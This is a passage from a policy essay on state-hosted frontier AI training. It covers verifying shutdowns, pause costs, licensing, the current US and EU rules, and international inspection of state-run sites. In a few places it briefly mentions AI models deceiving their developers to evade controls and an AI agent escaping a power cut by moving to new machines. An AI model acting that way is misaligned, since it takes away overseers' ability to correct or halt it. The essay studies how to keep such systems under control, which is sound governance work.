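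Outsiders can fairly easily confirm that power to a whole site is off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests measuring the site's power draw, finding out what backup generation it has, and perhaps using thermal images. If the operator unplugged only certain servers, inspectors would probably need cameras or access to the building. Cutting power to the whole site also stops any other computing there, which could include important services, so it is better to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers. The MIRI draft also calls on countries to do this, but because mixed sites might be harder to monitor. A state could do this when building a training site, but many existing data centers are already mixed.

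Any shutdown also depends on knowing where the chips are, which is one reason *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip consolidation among its measures.

### Keeping the chips off

If inspectors can't rule out prohibited work, the MIRI draft requires the operator to switch off the chips. Inspectors or another approved method must then continually verify that the chips stay off.

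A power meter alone would not be enough for this, because a closed facility still needs some electricity for lighting, security and maintenance. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) says that one H100 uses only about as much power as an average home, so hundreds could run on a small allowance. Suppose inspectors at the 100,000-chip site allow 1 megawatt, less than 1% of what the chips drew when they were working. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for 800 H100s. At the FP8 speed and 50% utilization that the MIRI draft assumes, six months of secret work would give:

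800 × (1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 0.50 × 15.7 million s ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is twelve times the level at which the draft bans training. Cooling and networking would use some of the megawatt, so the real figure would be lower, but inspectors would still need to disconnect the server halls and watch them. Nuclear inspectors already work this way. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA has more than 23,000 seals on equipment at nuclear facilities and over 1,400 surveillance cameras.

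They also mention ways to do it without inspectors. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their approval. The draft requires neither. These kill switches would shut the clusters off permanently, so they would be more useful for punishing a country that left the treaty than for a pause. Withholding approval would be easier to reverse, but it would probably require replacing or modifying existing chips.

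### What six idle months cost

Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s works out at $31,250 each, or about $3.1 billion for 100,000. If the chips last four years, six idle months use up an eighth of their useful life:

$3.125 billion × (0.5 ÷ 4) ≈ $390 million

If the chips have a three-year life, the loss is about $520 million, and if they have a five-year life, it is about $310 million. These figures leave out the building, the network, the staff and any lost sales. The site would save roughly 550,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, worth only $33 million at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. The estimate also treats chips as losing value mainly because better ones replace them. If a treaty paused everyone and slowed the production of new chips, the idle ones would lose value more slowly.

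Most pauses need not cost this much. When a developer stops a run partway, it can use the chips to answer customers' questions instead, provided that the overseer can distinguish this from training. Better monitoring therefore makes a pause cheaper, and the full cost arises when monitoring is too poor to allow any use of the chips.

At a private site, the owner bears the loss from a pause unless the government compensates it, which gives the owner a reason to fight the order. If the state owns the chips, taxpayers bear that loss, but companies training there as tenants would still lose time and have to pay their staff. The lease should therefore specify how much rent they owe during a pause. Waiving rent during a safety pause would make companies more willing to report problems, but it would also make officials more reluctant to order a pause, because the lost rent would come out of their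 own budget.

A government, though, may care less about the $390 million than about the delay. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

### Whether a state would stop its own project

Companies have reasons not to stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened that commitment in February 2026. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single government project would have no domestic competitor to worry about, and Forethought's point about a longer lead over China also suggests that it would have less reason to keep going.

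But the project would still have foreign competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse herself warns that if tests were inconclusive, the project might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear that an adversary would overtake it. The national project that Barnett and Scher describe is in a race with China from the start.

Recent events support the skeptics, though not conclusively. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google backed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, and that President Trump rejected it because he saw AI as a contest with China. But a company risks little by endorsing a slowdown that the government is going to refuse, and a president who opposes a general slowdown might still halt one dangerous run. The same government had forced Anthropic to withdraw models in June, which *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk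 to Canada's data centres* (Hogg, 2026) treats as a warning to investors. Those models belonged to a private company, however, and it would be much harder for the government to halt a project it had paid for and presented as vital to national security.

Custody of the compute therefore makes a government more able to pause training, but may make it less willing to do so. The risk that it won't pause is greatest when the same officials run the project and have the power to pause it. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would reduce this risk, because the project would need the board's consent to continue. A government site that hosted competing private developers would also carry less of this risk than a national project, since officials would have less prestige at stake in any one run.

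### What a shutdown leaves running

Barnett and Scher use the term "off switch" to mean the technology, laws and institutions that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, possibly for decades. The switch could have several levels that cover different activities or last for different periods, and a first version might work only within the United States. They divide a halt into an emergency response to the immediate danger, a pause of months to years, and a moratorium of years or longer. They leave open who would be in the chain of command and how many false alarms would be acceptable.

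Shutting one facility contributes mainly to the first two stages, and even there its effect is limited. Other sites can continue their own runs. Anyone with a copy of the saved weights and enough chips can resume training elsewhere, so the host has to secure every copy as well as the power supply. Models already released keep running in other data centers, and nobody can recall weights that are available for download. Colgan and colleagues add that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an AI agent can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

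Released models matter more as they become more capable. By August 2026, OpenAI had concluded that Astra posed a critical cybersecurity risk, a rating it reserves for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Running such a model is dangerous even if no one is still training it. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe through use alone, because governments would otherwise have to control inference too.

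Research on algorithms also continues during a pause. Scher argues that restricting chips without restricting research would let AI keep improving, often in ways that are hard to predict. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a run that needed 100,000 chips before a six-month pause would need about 58,000 afterward. A single breakthrough could do more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Idling chips would slow some of this research, which needs them for experiments, unless the experiments could move to another site.

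## State hosting and domestic licensing

A government could require a license for large training runs, wherever they take place, instead of hosting the runs so that it can stop them. Licensing would cost far less than building data centers. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a license to train a model, but several bills now in Congress come close to requiring one. What state hosting would add to licensing depends on how the license would work.

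### What a developer would need a license for

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at RAND, divides the making of a model into hardware, training and deployment (the finished model's release or use). A regulator could require a license for each. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where it allowed frontier training. OpenAI would need one license to train a model in one of those data centers and another to offer that model to customers.

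For the example run, the site's owner would first have to show that it could protect 100,000 chips and the weights on them. The developer would then describe the run and agree to security rules, such as limits on which employees could access the weights. Smith would also make the training license depend on regular, verified tests of the model's abilities. Permission to deploy would depend on the results and on a plan to watch for misuse afterward.

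A government could also merge the licenses. Smith describes two options: a license that a developer would obtain before starting and keep through release, or one that it would need only for release but that would set conditions on how it had trained the model. The release-only license is probably the easiest to administer, and it could cover a model trained abroad if the developer wanted American customers. But it comes too late if someone steals the weights during training, and it may never apply to a model that the developer uses only internally.

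### Making a state site part of the license

One of Smith's possible conditions is that developers train in secure facilities on secure hardware, and state hosting is a stricter version of this. A law could forbid runs above 10²⁶ FLOP except at sites that the government owns or guards. A less strict law would make the state site the default but let private sites qualify by passing the same inspections. Companies could then train elsewhere if the host treated them badly, but some frontier runs would be outside state custody.

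Hosting would mainly make the training license easier to enforce. Suppose the license for the example run requires a safety test once the run reaches 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilization, the run would reach that threshold after about 29 days, having used 70 million of its planned 216 million chip-hours. A state host could set its scheduling software to withhold the remaining chip-hours until the regulator approved the test results. A company training at its own site could continue past the threshold without approval and contest the fine afterward.

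The host could also hold the weights until the regulator allowed their release, whereas a company that trains at its own site has the weights whatever the regulator decides. The host loses this control once the weights leave its site, and a commercial model's weights would normally have to leave because serving customers takes far more chips than a state training site is likely to spare.

For the hardware license, hosting is a drawback. The state would be applying to itself, so somebody else would have to inspect the site.

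### Cloud companies as the checkpoint

The leading alternative is to have cloud companies check on their customers and report large training runs, as Heim and colleagues propose. They compare this role to that of airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and sometimes deny them boarding, and of banks, which check customers and keep records to prevent money laundering. If the law required a license to train, the cloud company would ask for it and refuse service to developers without one.

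The United States started on a limited version in 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers at frontier scale, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Stage | License for a private site | Cloud company as checkpoint | License that requires a state site |
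|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The owner applies, and inspectors check its security | The cloud company secures the site and keeps records | The state secures the site, and another body has to inspect it |
| Training | The developer applies, and the regulator penalizes violations | The cloud company checks the license, reports large runs and cuts off violators | The host releases chip time only as the license allows |
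| Deployment | The regulator approves release, but the developer already has the weights | The cloud company refuses to run an unlicensed model | The host keeps the weights until the regulator approves release |

The cloud scheme could begin sooner, since the buildings exist and the companies already collect usage data for billing. Its weakness is that a cloud company has a financial reason not to act against a large customer. A bank that reports a suspicious customer risks one account among many, but if Oracle cut off OpenAI at Stargate Abilene, it could lose the revenue from an entire campus. A state host's biggest advantage over a cloud company is that it has less money at stake. Random inspections would narrow that advantage, but Heim and colleagues note that neither the European nor the American rules of the time included a practical way to carry them out.

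Developers could avoid either arrangement by moving abroad. Heim and colleagues think their scheme depends on other countries adopting it, because developers could otherwise train where oversight is looser. Requiring developers to use a government's own site would burden them more than a reporting rule would, so it would give them more reason to leave.

### The rules in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Commission can fine violators or order a model off the market.

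The example run would pass the European threshold on its third day. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so they usually know before training starts that they will pass the threshold, and the Commission may hear of a run before it begins. This is the closest any rule in force comes to having developers declare a run in advance, but they don't have to wait for permission.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers don't need the state's approval to train or release a model, but they must publish a report when they release a new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that such incidents can include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, even if nobody is hurt. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish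 a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

California's SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The statute therefore covers both public compute and frontier oversight, but it does not connect them. CalCompute is meant to widen access to chips, and developers do not have to train their models there.

The federal government's main instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its planned release, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) by the law firm King & Spalding. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that national security agencies build a classified test of hacking ability to determine which models the order covers, and that a developer may ask whether its unreleased model is one of them.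 The order expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from the public and restored them on July 1. On June 26, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it openly, which it said the government had requested. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

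Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis. He had made the same argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. The description is fair, because a company that has watched the government remove a competitor's models will treat a request as close to an order. But the system has no published criteria. The administration reportedly finalized its framework in early August and declined to release it. In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

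The legal basis was also weak. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that a model's outputs don't exist until it generates them, and that the Commerce Department's export bureau has said potential access is not a release. The department could have listed the models themselves as controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule containing the category that would have covered model weights.

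The government took two leading models off the market without owning the data centers that ran them, so state hosting is not necessary for blocking a release. It could matter more during training, when a model has no outside users for an export rule to cut off.

### What the bills would add

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed the Secure AI Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release. According to King & Spalding, developers would not need approval to release the model and would not have to act on any weaknesses the agency found. Developers that withheld access would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model was on sale. That minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, or about 1% of the price of the example run's chips.

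Warner's bill identifies frontier models by what they can do, which avoids a fixed compute threshold that would go out of date. This wouldn't work for a license to train, because nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. A developer can, however, calculate a training run's FLOP in advance.

A second Warner bill would require any data center with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, roughly that of 20,000 H100s before cooling, to disclose its electricity use, water use and backup power. The government would publish the figures every year. Operators wouldn't have to report chip counts or training runs, but the list would be useful to a regulator compiling a register and to a foreign government.

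*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more recent proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the July version, which would apply to anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under both bills, independent organizations would do the testing.

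The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. The regulator could also hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" to development. Those inputs could presumably include compute, which would let the government cap the size of a training run. Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

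| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on training | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Notice at 10²⁵ FLOP, security and testing duties | The Commission can order a model off the market |
| California SB 53 | In force | Safety plans for large developers above 10²⁶ FLOP | Public report |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | None | Voluntary early access, with pressure to comply |
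| Secure AI Act (Warner) | Bill | None | Compulsory access for 21 days, no approval |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Revised bill | Audits and registration in the July version | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Bill | No license to train | Approval required |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Possible limits on growth and inputs | Government testing, with power to block |

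None of these would require a developer to train at a government site, judging by the accounts from King & Spalding and from Hashim and colleagues. The SAFE draft comes closest to supervising development, through evaluators at private companies, much as the MIRI draft treaty relies on monitors at private sites. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal leaves more room for state control. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Energy Department would evaluate advanced systems and recommend permanent federal oversight within 360 days. The options include licensing and even nationalization, but the department would only study them.

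The American bills are also a long way from becoming law. None of the eleven bills in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor by mid-September. The SAFE sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on December 2. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help because most of the sponsors are Democrats, but President Trump could still veto the bills.

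### Host, customer and regulator

With state hosting, the same government could rent out the chips, decide who may train on them, and buy the finished models for its own agencies. A defense department that wants a model quickly has a reason to press for that model's approval. Officials could also hint to a company that its next training run depends on accepting a government contract.

The United States had a similar arrangement for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated their safety until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave the regulation of commercial reactors to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The government's own weapons plants mostly stayed outside that commission's authority. Congress eventually created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee them, but the board's recommendations aren't binding. If AI followed the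 same path, an independent regulator would oversee private data centers but not the state's own training site.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is a more recent warning. Anthropic tried to insist on safeguards for military uses of its Claude models, and the Defense Department has been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The June export controls came during this dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government was punishing Anthropic more than responding to the model's dangers. The Center for American Progress article, though very critical of the administration, says the controls may have been legitimate. Outsiders can't tell which view is right, which is itself a problem when a regulator has a commercial quarrel with a company it regulates.

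Everyone noticed when Fable disappeared, but a host could apply pressure less visibly. If the host delayed a company's training run by three weeks and blamed a cooling fault, the company might suspect retaliation but would have trouble proving it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the Trump administration as regulating through broad executive discretion. Control over a scarce supply of chips would greatly expand that discretion.

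Assigning the roles to different departments would help somewhat. Smith considers the Commerce and Energy Departments as possible licensors and favors neither. Energy's advantage is its experience with supercomputers and nuclear secrets at its national laboratories. Those laboratories are also the obvious places to host training, so if Energy ran the site, Commerce or a new commission should issue the licenses. But both departments answer to the president, and a commission would be independent only as long as the president could not fire its members at will.

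### Auditors, Congress and courts

Six frontier companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have already agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. These pledges follow a September accord that President Trump called "morally binding", but they are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026).

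Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups have asked the Senate to require independent audits. Finding qualified auditors may be harder than passing the law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that there is no certified body of assessors yet, and no method for measuring some of the risks they would assess.

At a state site, auditors would have to examine the host as well as the developer. They would need to see who applied for chips, how long each company waited, and why each interruption happened, and check these records against the machines' logs. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would be a better choice for this than the hosting department's inspector general, because the president can fire inspectors general, as President Trump did to more than a dozen in a single night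 in January 2025.

Congress would have more influence over a public data center than over a private one because it would fund the public one. It could attach conditions to the money, including a published queue and equal terms for all licensed developers. Conner's August article calls for mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override when the government restricts a model. Those safeguards should also cover chip allocation, since a company that can't get chips can't train a model in the first place. Congress is slow, though, and Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator. Congress would be better at setting the terms in advance than at settling a dispute over a training run already under way.

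A state host can stop a training run without a judge's order, so the company, rather than the state, would have to go to court to get the run restarted. The delay would hurt the company, which might win its case after a competitor had already released a similar model.

Anthropic's draft bill, described in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), would let a judge in Washington prohibit the release or use of a model only if there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. That threshold may suit a finished product, but a half-trained model would seldom meet it, even if its test results were alarming. A better rule for training might let the host pause a run for two weeks on its own authority, with public notice, and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

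A company might also have weaker rights as a tenant than as a license holder. Courts often give the government more freedom when it manages its own property than when it regulates other people's, though the Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that the government can't end a contract to punish a contractor's speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path to regulating models whose weights anyone can download. A rule about where a company may train might be easier to defend than a ban on publishing the resulting weights, but a court would still ask why a secure private site wasn't good enough.

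Secrecy could keep a judge from getting a useful answer. King & Spalding points out that Warner's bill doesn't specify how companies would take part in a classified review or how anyone would resolve a dispute over test results. If the host stopped a run because of classified tests, the company might not learn what to fix. The hosting law should therefore guarantee that some of the company's lawyers and engineers can get the clearances needed to see the evidence.

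## What foreign inspectors could verify at a state-run site

A government that suspects a company can subpoena its suppliers, search its offices and question its staff under oath. Foreign inspectors at a government's own training site can do these things only with help from the government they are checking, which may be breaking the agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the state that has to demonstrate compliance the Prover and the state that judges the evidence the Verifier. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each country would have both roles.

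*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise assumes that the likely cheats are states with plenty of money and skill, and that governments play a major role in AI development. A state-run site fits these assumptions.

### Records that pass through the host

Suppose the American government hosts the example run of 100,000 H100s for 90 days and invites Chinese inspectors to check it. They receive the declaration, chip register, power readings, job logs and hashes of the saved weights, and everything matches.

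If a company had supplied these five records, their agreement would be strong evidence, because faking them all would require accomplices at the electricity utility, the chip supplier and perhaps the regulator, any of whom might refuse or talk. Their agreement is much weaker evidence when a government supplies them, because it could put pressure on all of these accomplices and classify the operation. The Chinese inspectors would need some evidence that no American had handled, such as a reading from a meter they had brought and sealed themselves.

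The case for keeping sites in private hands is weaker in China than in the United States, because a 2017 Chinese law requires organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. American inspectors would therefore have little reason to treat a Chinese cloud company's logs as independent of the government.

Foreign inspectors would have the four tasks that Baker and colleagues set for any overseer: confirming that a declared run matches the host's description, checking that it follows the rules, accounting for the other computing at known sites, and ruling out hidden sites. The first two tasks concern correctness, and the last two concern completeness.

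A state-run site could make the first three easier, since the chips are together, one operator schedules them and there are few customers to sort through. Hidden sites are as much of a problem as they are for a domestic regulator. The 100,000 chips in the example are about half a percent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide, so even a perfect inspection would reveal nothing about the other 99.5%. A government can prove that it did a particular run by letting someone repeat part of it, but it cannot prove in the same way that it did no others, however many sites it opens. Harack and colleagues list this asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the basic difficulties of the subject.

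### Six layers, and what custody does to them

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three based on hardware and three on people. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, and together they would cover for one another's failures. State custody affects them differently:

| Layer | Where a state-run site helps | Where it hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | One operator can install a single approved chip and software version | The host has the chips to itself for years and may have influence over the supplier |
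| Network taps | Builders can document every cable and leave room for the taps | Taps copy the data that the host most wants to protect |
| Power meters and other sensors | All the supply lines lead to one fenced site | The host controls the substation, and both sides have to guard the computers that analyze the readings |
| Whistleblowers | Staff lists show who should have known about a run | Vetting and secrecy laws discourage anyone from talking |
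| Interviews | Inspectors can ask for people by their role in the run | The host can coach them, or withhold them as too sensitive |
| National intelligence | The site is a fixed and known target | The host's counterintelligence service protects it |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the hardware layers until research progresses substantially. A treaty signed next year would therefore have to rely on the layers that depend on people, which state custody weakens most. In five years, with good taps and sensors, state custody might weaken verification much less.

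Harack and colleagues give a similar schedule. They judge that rules about what data centers compute cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty may have to cover even those uses. If they are right, government secrecy makes verification slower and more expensive but not impossible.

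Until the hardware is ready, inspectors would have to rely on physical access, as in the MIRI draft treaty. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes an especially confident case for this approach. It describes inspectors working alongside staff at laboratories and data centers, examining the hardware and asking people about their work, and argues that this would make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide. It cites nuclear plants and banks as precedents, but those are mostly cases of a government inspecting businesses in its own country, and a bank can't classify its records as a state could.

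### Why a host might refuse

Access also gives inspectors information they do not need. At the example site, someone checking the chip count would learn how the guards rotate, where the cooling is vulnerable and how quickly the operator can replace failed servers. An inspector who reran part of the training might learn methods that took the developer years to work out.

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made this the center of a general theory in 2020, in an article on why arms control is so rare. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies it to AI. In their account, a state needs enough transparency to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same transparency can expose weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. Put simply, let N be the least access that would reassure the inspecting side and T the most that the host can safely tolerate.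 An agreement is possible only if:

N ≤ T

Both sides may want an agreement and still fail to reach one, because one side needs more access to verify compliance than the other will allow.

State custody probably lowers N a little, because a single well-documented site takes less searching. It could lower T a lot. A commercial campus holds important commercial secrets, but its owner already shares them with suppliers, insurers and departing employees. A government site may also hold classified test results, military versions of the model and details of its defenses against foreign spies, and the inspection team may include such spies.

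According to the MIRI draft, one advantage of consolidating compute is that rivals could strike a country's known sites if it broke out of the treaty. That gives the host a reason to keep inspectors away from the substation.

Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. Better AI tools would let inspectors detect more violations from the same data, but would also let them infer more about everything else at the site. A power trace that reveals only whether chips are training today might reveal the model's design in three years. The host would then want to withdraw a meter it had accepted in good faith. Domestic opponents of the treaty could cite any remaining uncertainty to demand more access to the other side's sites. If Daley is right, a country would have to keep reassessing what level of access is safe.

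### Keeping AI away from military sites

Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, but governments tend to do the opposite. Military bases and weapons laboratories are natural places for a national training center because they already have fences, guards, cleared staff and sometimes spare power.

Inspectors on their way to the server hall might see something sensitive that is unrelated to the inspection, so the host would have good reason to keep them out. A refusal would then be weak evidence that the host is violating the treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and note that nuclear inspectors already presume that a state which won't cooperate has something to hide. This presumption is fair only if states that are complying rarely refuse.

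Some invented numbers show how much the location could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the host is cheating, and that a cheating host would turn inspectors away 90% of the time. If an honest host would turn them away with probability r, then after a refusal:

P(cheating) = (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × r)

At a commercial campus, an honest host might refuse 5% of inspectors' requests, and a refusal would raise their estimate of the chance that the host is cheating from 10% to 67%. At a missile base, an honest host might refuse 60% of requests, so a refusal would raise the estimate from 10% to only 14%. The inspecting government could hardly justify sanctions with a 14% chance of cheating. Repeated refusals would be stronger evidence, but only if the reasons for them differed from one visit to the next.

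A state that wants its training site to be useful in a treaty should put it on separate land, with its own fence and power line and no other secret work inside. This costs more than using part of an existing base. It also somewhat reduces the benefit of state custody, because the site can't share the base's guards and security staff.

### Three inspections or seven

American and Soviet negotiators faced this problem in early 1963 while discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so both governments accepted that some on-site inspections would be necessary. According to Daley, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and the treaty's wording.

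Neither number came from seismology. As Daley puts it, each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, given that every visit was also an opportunity for espionage. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the instruments record 100 ambiguous tremors a year, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose at random which to investigate. The chance that they visit at least one test is:

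With three inspections: 1 − (95 × 94 × 93) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 14%

With seven inspections: about 31%

Seven inspections would be more than twice as likely as three to catch a cheat (31% versus 14%), but the cheat would probably escape under either. Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors. Even so, there is no technical reason to accept 31% and reject 14%. Better seismology would have helped both governments by shortening the list of tremors that needed a visit.

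Inspectors of AI training could have a much longer list of unexplained events. At the false-alarm rate of Kimpson's current monitor, one in 8.8 hours, a single chip would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year and the example run about 25 million. That rate is based on only one false alarm, which is far too little data to make it reliable. Combining readings from many chips should also remove most false alarms. But if 100 unexplained alarms remained at the end of the year, the two governments would again be arguing over whether to allow three visits or seven.

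The negotiators never closed the gap. The treaty they signed later in 1963 left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection, and both countries went on testing underground for decades. An AI treaty could easily have a similar omission, covering commercial data centers, where access is tolerable, and exempting government ones. Nuclear inspections already provide a precedent for such an exemption. Because the United States and China are nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA inspects only civilian facilities that they have offered, and the American agreement excludes those with direct national security significance. If an AI treaty had a similar exemption, moving frontier training to a state-run site would put it beyond inspectors' reach, the opposite of what supporters of state hosting intend.

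### Looking without learning too much

Diplomats and engineers have worked on this problem since the Cold War, and several of their methods could apply to a training site. These methods are meant either to reduce the access inspectors need or to increase the access a host can tolerate.

Managed access is the most familiar approach. The host lets inspectors in but controls their route and covers what they don't need to see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a host may shroud equipment and log off its computers before the visit. At a data center, this works well for some checks. Inspectors could open randomly chosen cabinets, compare serial numbers with the register and check their own seals, while the host covered the screens and cable labels. It works badly for finding out what the chips are doing, because the activity on the computers is both what the host would like to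 hide and what inspectors came to check.

Daley therefore gives managed access a limited role. In his example treaty, China and the United States would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. A joint technical secretariat would compare tamper-evident records of chip use with the chip inventories, and would request managed access only if it found a discrepancy. This order is sensible because most of the reassurance would come from records, and visits would be rare. But the secretariat would have to trust the records, and at a state-run site the host could have influenced them.

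Inspectors could also stay outside the site and watch the gate. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as an agreement that new verification methods helped make possible. Under that treaty, American inspectors lived for 13 years beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, part of which closely resembled the banned SS-20. The Americans checked large vehicles as they left and could X-ray missile canisters, but they could not move freely through the production halls.

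State ownership does not by itself rule out useful inspection, since the missile factory at Votkinsk was also state-run. Inspection worked there because missiles had to leave through a gate large enough for them. Chips have to enter an AI facility the same way, so gate monitors could confirm how many are inside, and a meter on the power supply could put an upper bound on how much computing they do. But the finished model would leave through a cable, if it left at all, so gate monitors would not detect it. Gate monitoring would therefore suit a treaty that capped the number of chips at each site much better than one that set rules for training.

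To verify rules about training, the two sides would need instruments that reveal a result without revealing the data behind it. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA designed equipment to measure plutonium from dismantled warheads behind an electronic barrier, so that inspectors would see only a green or red light. No government ever put it into routine use. Harack and colleagues propose an AI version that combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centers with a mutually verified data center, where both sides trust the machines enough to analyze sensitive records on them.

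The host would suspect the inspectors of rigging the instruments to leak its secrets, and the inspectors would suspect the host of rigging them to falsely show compliance. The two sides could partly address this by building more devices than they need. If they make 20 identical devices, the inspectors can choose ten at random to take home and dismantle, and install the other ten. If the host had rigged four of the 20, the chance that all four escaped dismantling would be about 4%. This assumes that taking a device apart always exposes the rigging, which is optimistic for a complicated chip. Baker and colleagues list checking a manufactured chip against its published design as an open problem. The installed devices would also sit in the host's building for years, so they would need good seals and occasional replacement.

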